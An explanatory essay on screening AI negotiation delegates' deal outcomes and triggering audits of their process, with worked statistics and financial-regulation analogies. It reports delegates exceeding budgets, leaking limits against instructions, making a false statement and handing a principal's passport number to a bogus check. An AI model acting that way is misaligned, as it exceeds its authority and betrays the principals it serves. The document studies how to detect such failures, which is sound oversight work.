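# Outcome-Triggered Process Review for AI Negotiation Delegates

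## What a triggered review is and what it must catch

Outcome-triggered process review is a way of supervising delegates, which are AI agents that negotiate and close deals for people or firms. The person or firm is the principal, and the other side, human or AI, is the counterpart. An automatic screen that uses few resources checks the result of every deal, and a poor or odd result triggers a slower audit, which uses more resources, of how the delegate decided. Hospitals review unexpected deaths, and exchanges investigate suspicious trades, in much the same way.

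Neither stage is enough on its own. An auditor must read the messages and the principal's instructions, note which searches the delegate ran or skipped, and work out what a competent negotiator would have done with the same information. That is too expensive to do for every small purchase. Results are easy to check but ambiguous, because a price depends on the counterpart and on luck as well as on the delegate.

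Suppose a florist sends a delegate to buy a used delivery van for at most $12,000. The screen needs a benchmark, which is the result expected of a competent negotiator for this deal. Here it is $10,000, and prices for such vans vary around it with a standard deviation of $800. The deal score is the distance between the result and the benchmark in standard deviations, negative when the principal does worse. A purchase at $11,400 scores (10,000 − 11,400) / 800 = −1.75. A trigger is a measurable feature of a result that sets off a process review, in this case a low deal score, and the threshold is the value at which it fires. With a threshold of −1.5, the purchase at $11,400 goes to a reviewer, but one at $11,000, which scores −1.25, does not.

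In the process review, the reviewer sets the price aside and judges the delegate on what it knew, or should have found out, at the time. Whatever its result, a deal is sound if the process behind it was acceptable and faulty if a competent review would fault that process.

### Four combinations of process and result

Suppose the delegate compares a dozen listings, opens low, does not reveal the limit and closes at $9,700. The process and result are both good, the score is about +0.4, and no trigger fires.

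Now suppose it does the same work in a week when a courier firm is buying every van in the county. It pays $11,400, which may be the best anyone could have done. The deal is sound but the result is bad, so the trigger fires. The reviewer finds no fault, and the principal has paid for a false alarm.

A careless delegate might tell the seller in its first message that the florist can pay up to $12,000. The seller holds out, and the florist pays $11,900 for the van. The score of about −2.4 triggers a review, and the reviewer finds the disclosure in the log. The method exists to catch this kind of case, in which both the process and the result are bad.

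But the same sentence can also be harmless. If the seller is emigrating on Friday and has already decided to take $9,500, the florist gets the van at that price and is delighted. The process was just as faulty, but the score is +0.6, so no one opens the log, and the delegate may well write the same sentence to the next seller.

A trigger based on bad results leads to a review of a faulty deal only when the fault, or bad luck on top of it, makes the result bad enough. A faulty deal that triggers no review is a missed failure. If a delegate is careless but gets a good result through luck, the failure will be missed at any threshold that doesn't trigger reviews of good results.

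Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of AI agents on scheduling and buying tasks, sorts deals into the same four groups. It scores the result as the share of the available value that the agent won for its principal. It scores the process by comparing each of the agent's choices with what a fixed "reasonable agent" procedure would choose. That procedure gathers information first, opens with a position that favors the principal, and concedes late. With a cutoff of 0.5 on each score, deals are classed as robust (good process, good result), ineffective (good process, poor result), negligent (poor process, poor result) or lucky (poor process, good result).

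### Counting the errors

Four standard quantities describe how well a trigger sorts deals. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 deals of which 100 are faulty.

| | Faulty deals | Sound deals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all deals that are faulty (100 of 1,000, or 10%). Sensitivity is the share of faulty deals that the trigger flags (60 of 100, or 60%). Specificity is the share of sound deals that it leaves unflagged (810 of 900, or 90%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged deals that prove faulty (60 of 150, or 40%). The table also shows 40 missed failures and 90 false alarms, and the right balance between them depends on how serious each kind of error is.

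Reviewers notice positive predictive value day to day, and it changes with the base rate even when the trigger stays the same. If only 20 of the 1,000 deals are faulty, a trigger with the same sensitivity and specificity flags 12 faulty deals and 98 sound ones, and the positive predictive value drops from 40% to about 11%. An operator who replaces a poor delegate with a better one should therefore expect reviews to find fewer faults, and should not conclude that the trigger has broken.

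In Microsoft's buying tasks, nearly every model closed nearly every deal at close to the worst price its principal could accept. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of the tasks, so almost every deal flagged by a trigger on poor results would have involved negligence. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash as the delegate, roughly 90% of the tasks were ineffective, meaning the agent bargained diligently but still got a poor price. The same trigger would have fired about as often for these models, but at most about one flagged deal in ten would have involved negligence.

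That second figure depends on what counts as a faulty process. An agent passes Microsoft's diligence test if it matches the reasonable procedure in half of its choices, and a strict auditor would surely fault some of those deals. An operator also has to decide whether a delegate that tries hard but bargains badly has a faulty process. Until then, the positive predictive value isn't meaningful, because that decision can move it from near zero to near one.

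### What goes wrong in practice

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is an early and broad study of how delegates lose their principals' money. The researchers collected 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, and had one AI agent bargain as buyer against another as seller. Both agents knew the retail price. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer knew its budget. Nine models played both roles against one another and against themselves on 50 of the products. Each product was tested with five budgets, from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale. At the lowest budget no price suits both sides, so a competent buyer walks away. A negotiation ended when the buyer accepted or refused, or after 30 rounds.

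Buyers agreed to prices above their budget at rates from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Sellers went below wholesale cost at rates from 0.31% to 7.91%. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer of the nine models, but it exceeded its budget at a rate of 2.73%, well above the rate for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Good average prices therefore do not prove that a delegate respects its limit. These breaches are easy to catch because the principal has already supplied the limit, and the screen only has to compare it with the agreed price.

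Some buyers paid more than the retail price, mostly when their budget was generous. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked about the budget, the buyer disclosed it despite being instructed not to, and the seller then based its offers on that number. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided overpaying, but every other model did it in some cases. Comparing the price paid with the retail price would expose the error.

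Two other failures, deadlock and early settlement, are harder for a screen to catch. In a deadlock, the buyer kept pressing for reductions after the seller had named its lowest price, until the rounds ran out. This leaves no deal to score, so a screen limited to closed deals misses it. In early settlement, buyers with a budget at or above retail tended to accept the first price within it. The average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between the budgets at which buyers bargained hardest and least. A price accepted this way is within budget and often below retail, so it looks poor only when compared with a benchmark.

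The same goes for lack of skill. In 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, buyers on weaker models paid a DeepSeek-R1 seller 1.1% to 2.1% more than a DeepSeek-R1 buyer did. Sellers on weaker models did worse, earning 6.9% to 14.1% less from a strong buyer. Average payments ranged from about $1.2 million to $1.45 million, so the houses in the sample presumably dominate these figures. A 2% overpayment adds up over thousands of deals, but on the florist's van it is only $200, a quarter of a standard deviation, and no sensible threshold would trigger a review for that.

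The models in that study are now old, and their successors have had mixed results in later tests. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, through 1,800 price negotiations each against a simulated counterpart whose hidden limit and behavior the researchers had fixed. Leaving aside the older GPT-4o-mini, the models closed more than 93% of possible deals. Serious violations, such as offering a price worse than no deal, occurred in at most about 2% of episodes, and several models had none. The share of the available gain that models won for their side varied far more. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest closing rate but took 52% of the gain, while Claude Opus 4.6 took 69%. Every model also did worse when the counterpart's messages carried honest hints about its attitude than when they carried none. Zhang and colleagues attribute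 this to friendly wording that drew excessive concessions and pressure that led to brittle play.

GPT-5.4 took 53% of the available gain in that test and next to nothing in Microsoft's marketplace. The two settings differ in the counterpart and in how the bargaining opens, which was evidently enough to change the result. An operator who set a threshold for "poor" outcomes in one setting and applied it in the other would flag almost everything or almost nothing.

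Delegates still break their limits in some settings. *TERMS-Bench* pits one buyer against one seller. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), where a seller deals with several buyers, frontier models sold below cost at rates as high as 38.3%. Training on the task reduced the rate for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 7.5% to zero in 256 episodes. It is not obvious why one test gives 2% and another 38%, so a firm would do better to measure the rate on its own kind of deal than to rely on either figure.

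In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of procurement bargaining, more capable models captured more value and more reliably refused contracts that would leave the firm worse off than no contract. But even capable models often miss possible gains. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), Claude reached an efficient agreement only 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 14.5%, where "efficient" means that no change could help one side without hurting the other. About 8% of each model's agreements were both efficient and reasonably even.

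The openness and agreeableness that suit a general assistant may be part of the trouble. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) traces early disclosure, excessive accommodation and a preference for any agreement over none to these traits. Another part is anchoring, the pull of the first number offered. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each negotiate 100 sales against a copy of itself. The rank correlation between the opening offer and the final price, both measured relative to the two sides' limits, was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Opening offers also bunched at round figures such as 50, whatever the seller's cost. A reviewer with the log would spot a delegate that opens at 50 regardless of cost, which would be hard to detect from the final price alone, particularly when 50 happened to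 be a reasonable opening.

### Why complaints are a weak trigger

Complaints are an obvious trigger to try first, because a principal who feels badly served will complain and listening takes little effort. The best evidence on how well they would work comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. In December 2025 its AI model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then traded with one another on the office's Slack channels for a week, without going back to their principals for approval.

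Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus runs was binding, but participants didn't learn which run it was until the end. In that run, more than 500 items were listed and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People then brought in the goods and exchanged them. Across all four runs, the agents made 782 deals.

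The same people offered the same goods in every run, so we can separate the model's effect from that of the goods. In the mixed runs, participants with Opus completed about two more deals than participants with Haiku. Among the 161 items that sold at least twice, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are sizable relative to the median price of $12. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Telling the agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices or to the chance of a sale.

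Participants hardly noticed any of this. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction did not differ significantly either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result, a split that chance could easily produce. They saw the results of all four runs when making this comparison, which an ordinary principal never does.

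This evidence is limited. The participants were colleagues trading household clutter with a budget from their employer, and a person who doesn't mind losing three dollars on a plush toy might notice losing three thousand on a car. A weaker model is also different from a faulty process. Still, to complain about a price, the principal has to know roughly what a better delegate would have got, and few people who hand over a negotiation will find that out. Complaints would probably have low sensitivity as a trigger for poor prices.

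Complaints may do better on matters that the principal knows about and a price screen does not cover. One participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The price may have been good, and only he could say what was wrong. In another case, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, and one of the agents falsely said in passing that it had just moved into a new home. A reviewer would fault the false statement, but the outing went ahead happily, and neither the terms of the deal nor a complaint would have triggered a review.

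The snowboard example also suggests that a failure can start before any bargaining. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel in which employees at six offices traded books through their agents. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their principals, and much less because of how they traded. A process review that starts with the first offer would miss this, so it has to start with the intake and examine whether the delegate should have found out more.

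### Similar results, different processes

If similar results usually came from similar processes, screening results would be almost the same as screening processes. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. In their game, three players trade colored chips, and each player has their own private values for the chips. A player proposes a swap, and the other two accept or refuse. After nine proposals, each player's payoff is the gain in the value of their chips. The researchers had 216 people play, then replayed the same starting positions with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built statistical agent. Each group contained either only people or only one kind of agent.

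In the version with three chip colors, humans achieved 59% of the highest possible total gain and the best language-model agents 62%. Gemini did worse, at 42% to 45% across versions, and the statistical agent reached up to 80%. Humans and GPT-4o reached similar totals in very different ways. Humans tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and other players often refused. The language models offered more than they asked for, in some proposals five chips for one, and other players usually accepted. The models also committed chips early and then lacked them when a better trade came up.

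The models are from 2024 and the game is a toy, but the logic does not depend on either. A generous player among other generous players gets concessions in return, so the total is respectable. Against a player who only takes, it gets nothing back. Qian and colleagues warn of this exposure. For a triggered review, it means that a delegate can build up a clean record against soft counterparts with a process that will fail against the first hard one, and the screen will not flag the problem before then.

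How many faulty deals hide behind acceptable results? Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, offers something like a count. Liu had 17 open-weight models negotiate refunds, bills, deposits and sales for a simulated principal against a scripted counterpart, and checked the logs for breaches of duties that agency law places on human agents. Of the 13,755 agreements they reached, 48% involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality: the agent accepted terms below the principal's limit, skipped an approval it needed, or revealed something it should have kept private. The figure ran from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst, so the base rate depends heavily on which delegate one hires. (Liu did not test the leading closed models, and their figures may be lower.)

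Of the agreements with a breach, 29% still left the principal better off than at the limit. A trigger that flagged every agreement without such a gain would therefore have had a sensitivity of 71%. A stricter trigger would catch more breaches but also flag more sound deals.

The 71% figure is probably too high for ordinary counterparts. Once Liu's scripted counterpart learns the principal's limit, it always offers exactly that and does not move. In one episode, a model asked for $165 but mentioned in the same sentence that its client would accept $145, and the deal closed at $145. Liu notes that language models playing the counterpart often fail to use a limit they have learned, so against them more of these disclosures would still end in a decent price. Other breaches are unrelated to the price. Another model handed over its principal's passport number and home address to satisfy a bogus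 compliance check, and no price threshold would send that deal to a reviewer.

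## Measuring whether a deal was poor

Suppose a principal needs a used car within a week, and the delegate buys one from a dealer for $21,500. The screen needs a benchmark and a standard deviation to score that deal.

### Building the benchmark

The usual starting point is a set of comparable deals, here recent sales of similar cars. Each sale differs from the one under test, so the screen has to adjust its price for the differences. In the sale under test, the car has done 40,000 miles, the seller is a dealer and the buyer is in a hurry. This example assumes past sales show that every extra 1,000 miles lowers the price by $70, dealers get $900 more than private sellers, and buyers in a hurry pay $400 more. The five sales below are invented.

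| Price paid | Mileage | Seller | Buyer | Correction | Corrected price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,400 | 55,000 | Private | No hurry | +$2,350 | $17,750 |
| $18,800 | 30,000 | Dealer | No hurry | −$300 | $18,500 |
| $18,300 | 50,000 | Dealer | In a hurry | +$700 | $19,000 |
| $18,600 | 40,000 | Private | In a hurry | +$900 | $19,500 |
| $21,300 | 25,000 | Dealer | In a hurry | −$1,050 | $20,250 |

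The corrected prices average $19,000, which is the benchmark, and their standard deviation is about $950. The purchase scores (19,000 − 21,500) / 950 = −2.63. For a sale, the numerator is the price minus the benchmark. If competent buyers' prices follow a normal curve, about one in 230 of their purchases will score this low or lower.

Without the corrections, the same purchase would score −1.44, just short of the −1.5 threshold from the van example. The uncorrected prices average $18,480 with a standard deviation of about $2,100. The corrections move the average by only $520 but cut the standard deviation by more than half, which accounts for most of the change in the score.

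Five sales are far too few in practice, because a standard deviation estimated from them has a standard error of roughly 35%, compared with 10% for fifty sales. If the true spread were $1,300 rather than $950, the car would score −1.92. An operator with a few hundred past sales can use regression to estimate the corrections and the remaining spread together. From here on, we treat $19,000 and $950 as figures from a sample of that size.

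The safe rule is to correct the benchmark only for circumstances the delegate did not cause. If the principal asked for a car within a week, the benchmark should include the $400 for urgency. If the principal allowed a month and the delegate did nothing for three weeks, the same correction would hide the effect of the delegate's delay. Likewise, a delegate that never looked at private sellers shouldn't get the $900 allowance for buying from a dealer unless the principal chose the dealer.

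The score also depends on whose deals go into the sample. If the operator uses the delegate's own past purchases, the delegate's habits become the standard, so a delegate that always reveals its limit will score about zero on average. Asking prices are easier to find than sale prices, but they reflect what sellers hope to get. Old sales mislead when the market moves. In the week when the courier firm was buying every van in the county, any buyer would have seemed to overpay compared with the previous month's prices.

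The corrections don't account for hidden defects, how badly the seller wanted to sell, luck, or differences in skill among the buyers, so these all remain in the spread. The wider the spread, the larger an overpayment has to be before it shows in the score.

Dividing by the spread lets an operator compare different kinds of goods. Firms looking for market abuse also have to allow for differences between instruments. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial markets, warned them in its newsletter *Market Watch 69* (2022) against using one alert threshold for all instruments. Its example was a price move in a stock on AIM (London's market for smaller companies), a FTSE 100 stock, a government bond and a corporate bond. The size of move that deserves a review is usually quite different for each. A common threshold will therefore be too high or too low for some of them, or,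 if set for the most sensitive instrument, will produce many false alerts.

An office that buys both cars and printer paper has the same problem. Paying 5% over the benchmark is one standard deviation for the car, but it might be five for the paper if paper prices have a standard deviation of only 1%. The deal score accounts for this only if the operator estimates a separate spread for each kind of purchase. The score also doesn't measure the size of the loss. On a $240 order of paper, a score of −5 means that the firm lost $12, so the threshold has to take into account the amount lost as well as how unusual the price was.

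### Kinds of trigger

A low deal score is one of several possible triggers. The simplest trigger fires when the delegate breaches an explicit limit, and checking it requires only the limit and the final terms. False alarms should be rare because there are few innocent explanations, perhaps a recording error or permission that the principal gave midway. This trigger would catch the over-budget purchases that Zhu and colleagues counted, if it uses the full cost. If the principal's limit is $22,000, a price of $21,500 passes, but a $700 preparation fee takes the total over. The trigger misses every bad deal within the limit. Without the fee, it would miss the car deal that scored −2.63, and it catches even less when a principal sets a generous limit for fear of losing the car.

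The low deal score covers that gap and measures how bad the price was. It needs a good set of comparable sales, which may not exist for a painting or an oddly shaped building. It misses lucky deals and small overpayments, as the van examples showed.

A third kind of trigger fires when the delegate closes no deal although one was available. To use it, the operator needs records of failed negotiations. The best evidence that a deal was available is usually the counterpart's last offer. Suppose the dealer came down to $19,400 and the delegate, with a limit of $22,000, walked away. That deal would have scored −0.42, which is quite ordinary, so a reviewer should find out why the delegate refused. There may be a good reason, such as a better car elsewhere. If the dealer later sold the same car to someone else at a price within the limit, that is also evidence that a deal was available. This trigger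 misses cases where the counterpart would have agreed to a price that neither side proposed, or where the delegate never contacted a willing seller.

Some securities firms have left a similar gap. The FCA found that they did not monitor all their cancelled and amended orders, even though orders that never become trades can be critical for detecting certain kinds of manipulation.

A fourth kind of trigger flags negotiations that settle unusually early or go on unusually long. It needs a time-stamped log of offers and a record of what is normal for that type of deal, but no one has to read the messages. If the dealer asks $19,900 and the delegate accepts at once, the score alone (−0.95) would not trigger a review, but a buyer who takes the first price on a used car has probably paid too much. Thirty rounds without movement suggest a deadlock. Fixed-price sellers and good first offers will cause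 false alarms, though the operator can remove most of those caused by good offers by also requiring a score below zero. The trigger misses a delegate that reveals its limit in the first message and then haggles for eight rounds just below it, because the log of offers looks normal.

The last kind is a complaint or a payment dispute. Complaints are a poor guide to prices, as *Project Deal* suggested, but they can reveal a delivery that never came or a subscription that the delegate accepted without telling the principal. A dispute from the counterpart may be the first sign that the delegate made a promise it had no authority to make. The operator needs a way to match each complaint to the log of the deal, and has to keep the log long enough to cover disputes that arrive weeks after closing. The FCA saw a small number of firms make a similar mistake about time. Their insider-dealing alerts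 covered only trades in the 24 hours before inside information became public, although the information might have existed for much longer.

Each trigger misses different things, so an operator will normally want several, but each one adds false alarms. If five triggers each independently flag 4% of sound deals, together they flag about 18%. Triggers can also stop working because of bad data or faulty alert logic, a problem the UK's Financial Conduct Authority discussed in *Market Watch 79* (2024).

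### When price is only part of the deal

Some terms can be converted into money. If the dealer included a twelve-month warranty that costs $600 elsewhere, the effective price of the car is $20,900 and the score rises to −2.00. Delivery charges, trade-in allowances and payment dates can be converted the same way. The operator should set the conversions before the deal closes, because someone defending a high price afterwards could overvalue the extras.

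Other terms work better as limits. For example, a principal can forbid the delegate to share identity documents. One model in Liu's test handed over a passport number, which a text search of the messages could have caught.

For terms that fit neither treatment, the screen can still check whether the delegate turned down an offer that was better than the final deal in some respect and worse in none. If it refused $21,000 with a warranty and later paid $21,500 for the same car without one, the deal is poor whatever the principal's tastes. The check needs only the offers in the log. But most pairs of offers involve a trade-off, and the check can't detect a better package that nobody proposed. Such packages are probably common, given how few agreements in *From Chats to Markets* were efficient.

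Vague preferences are harder because the benchmark depends on something the principal never said. Suppose the principal asks for "something reliable, fairly soon". The delegate pays $20,700 for a car that is ready today, and the benchmark for one that arrives within the week is $19,000. If having the car today is worth *v* dollars to the principal, the score is (19,000 + *v* − 20,700) / 950, which is −1.79 if *v* is zero and −0.21 if *v* is $1,500. With a threshold of −1.5, the trigger should fire if *v* is below $275, but the screen cannot determine whether it is.

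The operator could flag the deal only if the score is low for every plausible value of *v*, but would then miss more failures. Flagging it if the score is low for any plausible value would cause more false alarms. It would be better for the delegate to ask what an earlier delivery is worth before negotiating, and to record the answer. *Project Swap* showed that a short interview does not settle everything, but one question about speed would have settled the value of *v* here.

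### Best execution

US stockbrokers owe their customers "best execution", a duty that has been in the industry's rules since 1968. The standard separates the price from the process, and brokers use prices to find failures in the process. The current version is Rule 5310 (*5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning*) of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the US securities industry regulates its brokers.

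FINRA Rule 5310 requires a broker to use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market, so that the customer's price is as favorable as possible under prevailing conditions. The factors FINRA considers include the character of the market, the size and type of the trade, the number of markets the broker checked, whether the broker could reach the quoted price, and the customer's instructions. The achieved price is not on that list. The MSRB, which writes the equivalent rule for municipal bond dealers, says that a dealer can fail to get the best possible price and still have used reasonable diligence.

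Even so, firms look for lapses in diligence mainly by comparing prices. A broker that does not review every order must conduct a "regular and rigorous" review at least once a quarter, for each security and type of order. It compares the prices its customers got with the best quotes at the time and with what competing markets could have offered. It also considers speed, transaction costs, customers' needs and how often limit orders (orders to trade only at a stated price or better) go through. If markets differ materially, the broker must either change where it sends orders or justify not doing so. A poor comparison therefore does not establish a breach.

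Between reviews, firms use exception reports, which list the trades that fall outside set bounds. FINRA's *Customer Order Handling*, a page of regulatory findings and advice, includes them among effective practices, along with committees that meet at least quarterly. FINRA also advises firms to re-evaluate their thresholds for slow execution against current industry statistics. The same would be wise for an abnormal-course trigger, since what counts as a slow negotiation will change as delegates get faster. FINRA supplies an exception report of its own, FINRA's *Best Execution Outside-of-the-Inside Report Card*, in which a firm can look up its flagged trades month by month. (The "inside" is traders' jargon for the best bid and offer.)

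FINRA found that some firms never compared their results with what they could have got in competing markets, which is much the same mistake as building a benchmark from the delegate's own purchases. Others left out certain types of order, or had no written procedure for securities with few quotes.

That last failing is the most relevant to delegates, because a used car is more like a rarely traded bond than like a share in a large company. When quotes are scarce, FINRA expects a broker to be especially diligent. The broker must have a written procedure for working out the best market and document that it followed it. It should look at earlier trades in the same security and generally seek quotes from other sources. An operator could adopt nearly all of this, and a written procedure would also stop anyone from choosing the comparable sales after seeing the result.

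Rule 5310 also covers cases where the customer chose the counterpart. If a customer, unprompted, tells the broker to send an order to a particular market, the broker need not look for a better one, but it must still handle the order promptly and on the customer's terms.

A mechanical test of diligence, such as requiring quotes from three sellers, can delay a deal without improving it. Brokers once had to follow a "Three Quote Rule" for certain securities, but FINRA replaced it with guidance on diligence. According to a notice reproduced by Justia (2011), FINRA considered the rule overly prescriptive and found that it often delayed customers' orders without benefiting them. A delegate that must collect three quotes could similarly lose a good car while waiting for the third.

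### FINRA's questions about benchmarks

Price comparison works well for US stocks partly because the benchmark is good. A public data feed shows the national best bid and offer (NBBO), the highest price among displayed buy orders and the lowest among displayed sell orders. Since 2005 the trade-through rule, Rule 611 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has generally barred trades at a price worse than the best automated quote on another exchange.

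The SEC voted unanimously in June 2026 to propose scrapping that rule (Gillison, 2026, *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap 'order protection rule'*). Jamie Selway, the SEC's director of trading and markets, expects the change in the first quarter of 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*). The feed would still publish the NBBO, but the rule would no longer stop anyone from trading at a worse price.

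In response, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026) put a long list of questions to the industry, with comments due by September 25. Several concern the benchmark, including whether the NBBO will remain an important measure and whether a short-term average, weighted by time or by the volume traded at each price, would suit some orders better. FINRA also asked how firms judge prices today in markets without a consolidated quote, such as overnight trading. It asked whether guidance should recognize urgency and the customer's concern about leaking information, and whether to create "safe harbors" under which, for instance, a large order that met a specified benchmark would count as compliant.

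The operator of a delegate also has to choose between a best quote and an average as the benchmark. If the benchmark is the best price on offer anywhere, nearly every car buyer will score below zero, and the operator will have to lower the threshold to compensate. An average of completed deals is closer to what a competent negotiator would get. But that average becomes easier to beat if negotiators in general get worse, and a firm that does much of the buying in a market is partly comparing its results with its own deals.

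A safe harbor for deals that meet the benchmark would be a mistake for delegates because it would excuse every faulty deal with an acceptable price.

SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, raises a different objection in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), a letter to the SEC. It argues that without the trade-through rule, the NBBO may come to include quotes that a broker can't practically reach. These quotes might be subject to a deliberate delay, or be on an exchange whose fees no reasonable firm would pay for the few shares on offer. Brokers would then have to justify individual trades afterwards against prices they could not have obtained. SIFMA also fears that examiners will presume a failure of best execution whenever a trade's price is worse than a displayed quote.

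SIFMA's members would prefer lighter scrutiny, but both points also apply to delegates. A benchmark for car prices should exclude a listing that sold last week and one at the other end of the country. Review is pointless if the reviewer treats the trigger as proof of fault.

The FINRA notice also touches on vague instructions. An order is "not held" if the customer gives the broker discretion over time and price, and "held" if the broker must try to execute it immediately. FINRA has seen firms put blanket clauses in customer agreements that class some or all of a customer's orders as not held, and it is concerned about small customers who expect an immediate trade at the best available price. A company that sells delegates could write a similar clause that leaves timing and price to the delegate's judgment in every instruction. It would then be hard to call any price or delay a departure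 from instructions, so the operator should take the benchmark from what the principal actually asked for.

In its notice, FINRA also discusses which orders should be reviewed individually. It currently expects a broker that fills a customer's order from its own inventory to review that order individually, because the broker has a conflict of interest. By the same reasoning, an operator that earns a commission from certain sellers should screen each purchase from them, even if it checks other purchases only in batches.

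### Cancelling trades on price alone

Stock markets also have rules that cancel a trade because its price was absurd, without any review of how the trader decided. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* applies to trades in listed stocks that take place off the exchanges. A FINRA officer compares the trade with a reference price, normally the last reported sale before it, and may cancel the trade if the gap reaches these percentages:

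| Reference price | Normal trading hours | Outside normal hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |

The percentages for normal hours now apply only to stocks outside the "Limit Up-Limit Down" plan, which sets price bands to prevent extreme trades. Trades in stocks inside the plan can be reviewed during the day only in special cases, such as when the bands were unavailable. The percentage is 10% at any price level when a disturbance affects five to nineteen securities within five minutes, and 30% when it affects twenty or more. The officer should generally act within 30 minutes of learning of the trade.

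In cases involving fewer than five securities, the officer may consider factors besides price, such as system malfunctions, news about the company and the stock's volatility. These factors help show whether the price was an error, but the officer does not ask whether the trader had looked for a better one.

Exchanges used the same approach after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. They cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, all at prices at least 60% away from the reference price, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. An investor who sold at 55% below the reference price had to bear the loss, however reasonable the order was.

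A rule like this is workable because it only undoes the trade, without assigning blame, and because a sale moments earlier usually gives a reliable reference price. Used cars have no such reference. A 3% band around the $19,000 benchmark ends at $19,570, only 0.6 standard deviations above the benchmark. If prices follow a normal curve, more than a quarter of competent purchases will cost more than that.

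A much wider band could still be useful for gross errors. A principal might have the delegate ask for a clause that lets either side cancel within an hour if the price is more than 30% from an agreed benchmark. For the car, 30% is $5,700, or six standard deviations. Either side could then cancel a deal caused by a mistyped digit without anyone having to decide whose fault it was. The purchase at $21,500 falls within this band, so it would still go to a reviewer.

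## Reviewing only bad results, or unusually good ones too

If the delegate had paid $16,500 for that car instead of $21,500, the deal score would have been +2.63 instead of −2.63. None of the price triggers described so far would send such a purchase to a reviewer. Whether a reviewer should see it depends mostly on which faults the delegate tends to have.

### Careless and reckless delegates

Suppose we sort results into low, middle and high. A careless delegate skips searches and takes early offers. A reckless one bluffs and makes take-it-or-leave-it demands, which sometimes win a bargain and sometimes drive off a good seller.

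| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Careless | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Reckless | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Careless ÷ diligent | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Reckless ÷ diligent | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.67 |

The last two rows are likelihood ratios. A ratio above 1 is evidence of the fault, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. A careless delegate is 2.5 times as likely as a diligent one to get a low result, but only a third as likely to get a high one, so a lower-tail trigger, which fires only on results below a cutoff, suits carelessness. Recklessness needs a two-tailed trigger because both extremes are evidence of it.

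Whether unusually good results are worth reviewing is still an open question. Suppose that of 1,000 deals, 900 were negotiated diligently, 50 carelessly and 50 recklessly.

| Result | Deals | Careless | Reckless | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 225 | 25 | 20 | 20% |
| Middle | 475 | 20 | 5 | 5% |
| High | 300 | 5 | 25 | 10% |

Reviewing high results as well as low ones raises sensitivity from 45% to 75%, but it also raises the number of reviews from 225 to 525. The fault rate among the 300 added deals is 10%, the same as the base rate, so an operator who wants to find faults of any kind would do as well by picking 300 deals at random. With these probabilities, high results are faulty more often than average only if reckless deals outnumber careless ones.

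Reviewing unusually good results is more useful when recklessness does more damage. If a reckless deal is ten times as harmful as a careless one, reviewing a high result uncovers about 50% more harm on average than reviewing a random one. Low results are still slightly better to review than high ones, even for finding recklessness alone, so an operator who can review only one tail should choose the lower.

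### Why the classic models favor bad results

Economists have worked on this problem since Baiman and Demski (1980), in *Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems*, posed it as the choice of an "investigation region", the set of results after which a principal pays for a second, imperfect signal of an agent's effort. The result itself is the first signal, and it depends on both effort and luck. The agent in these models is a person who dislikes effort and risk. The principal commits in advance to an investigation rule and to a pay scale that depends on everything observed.

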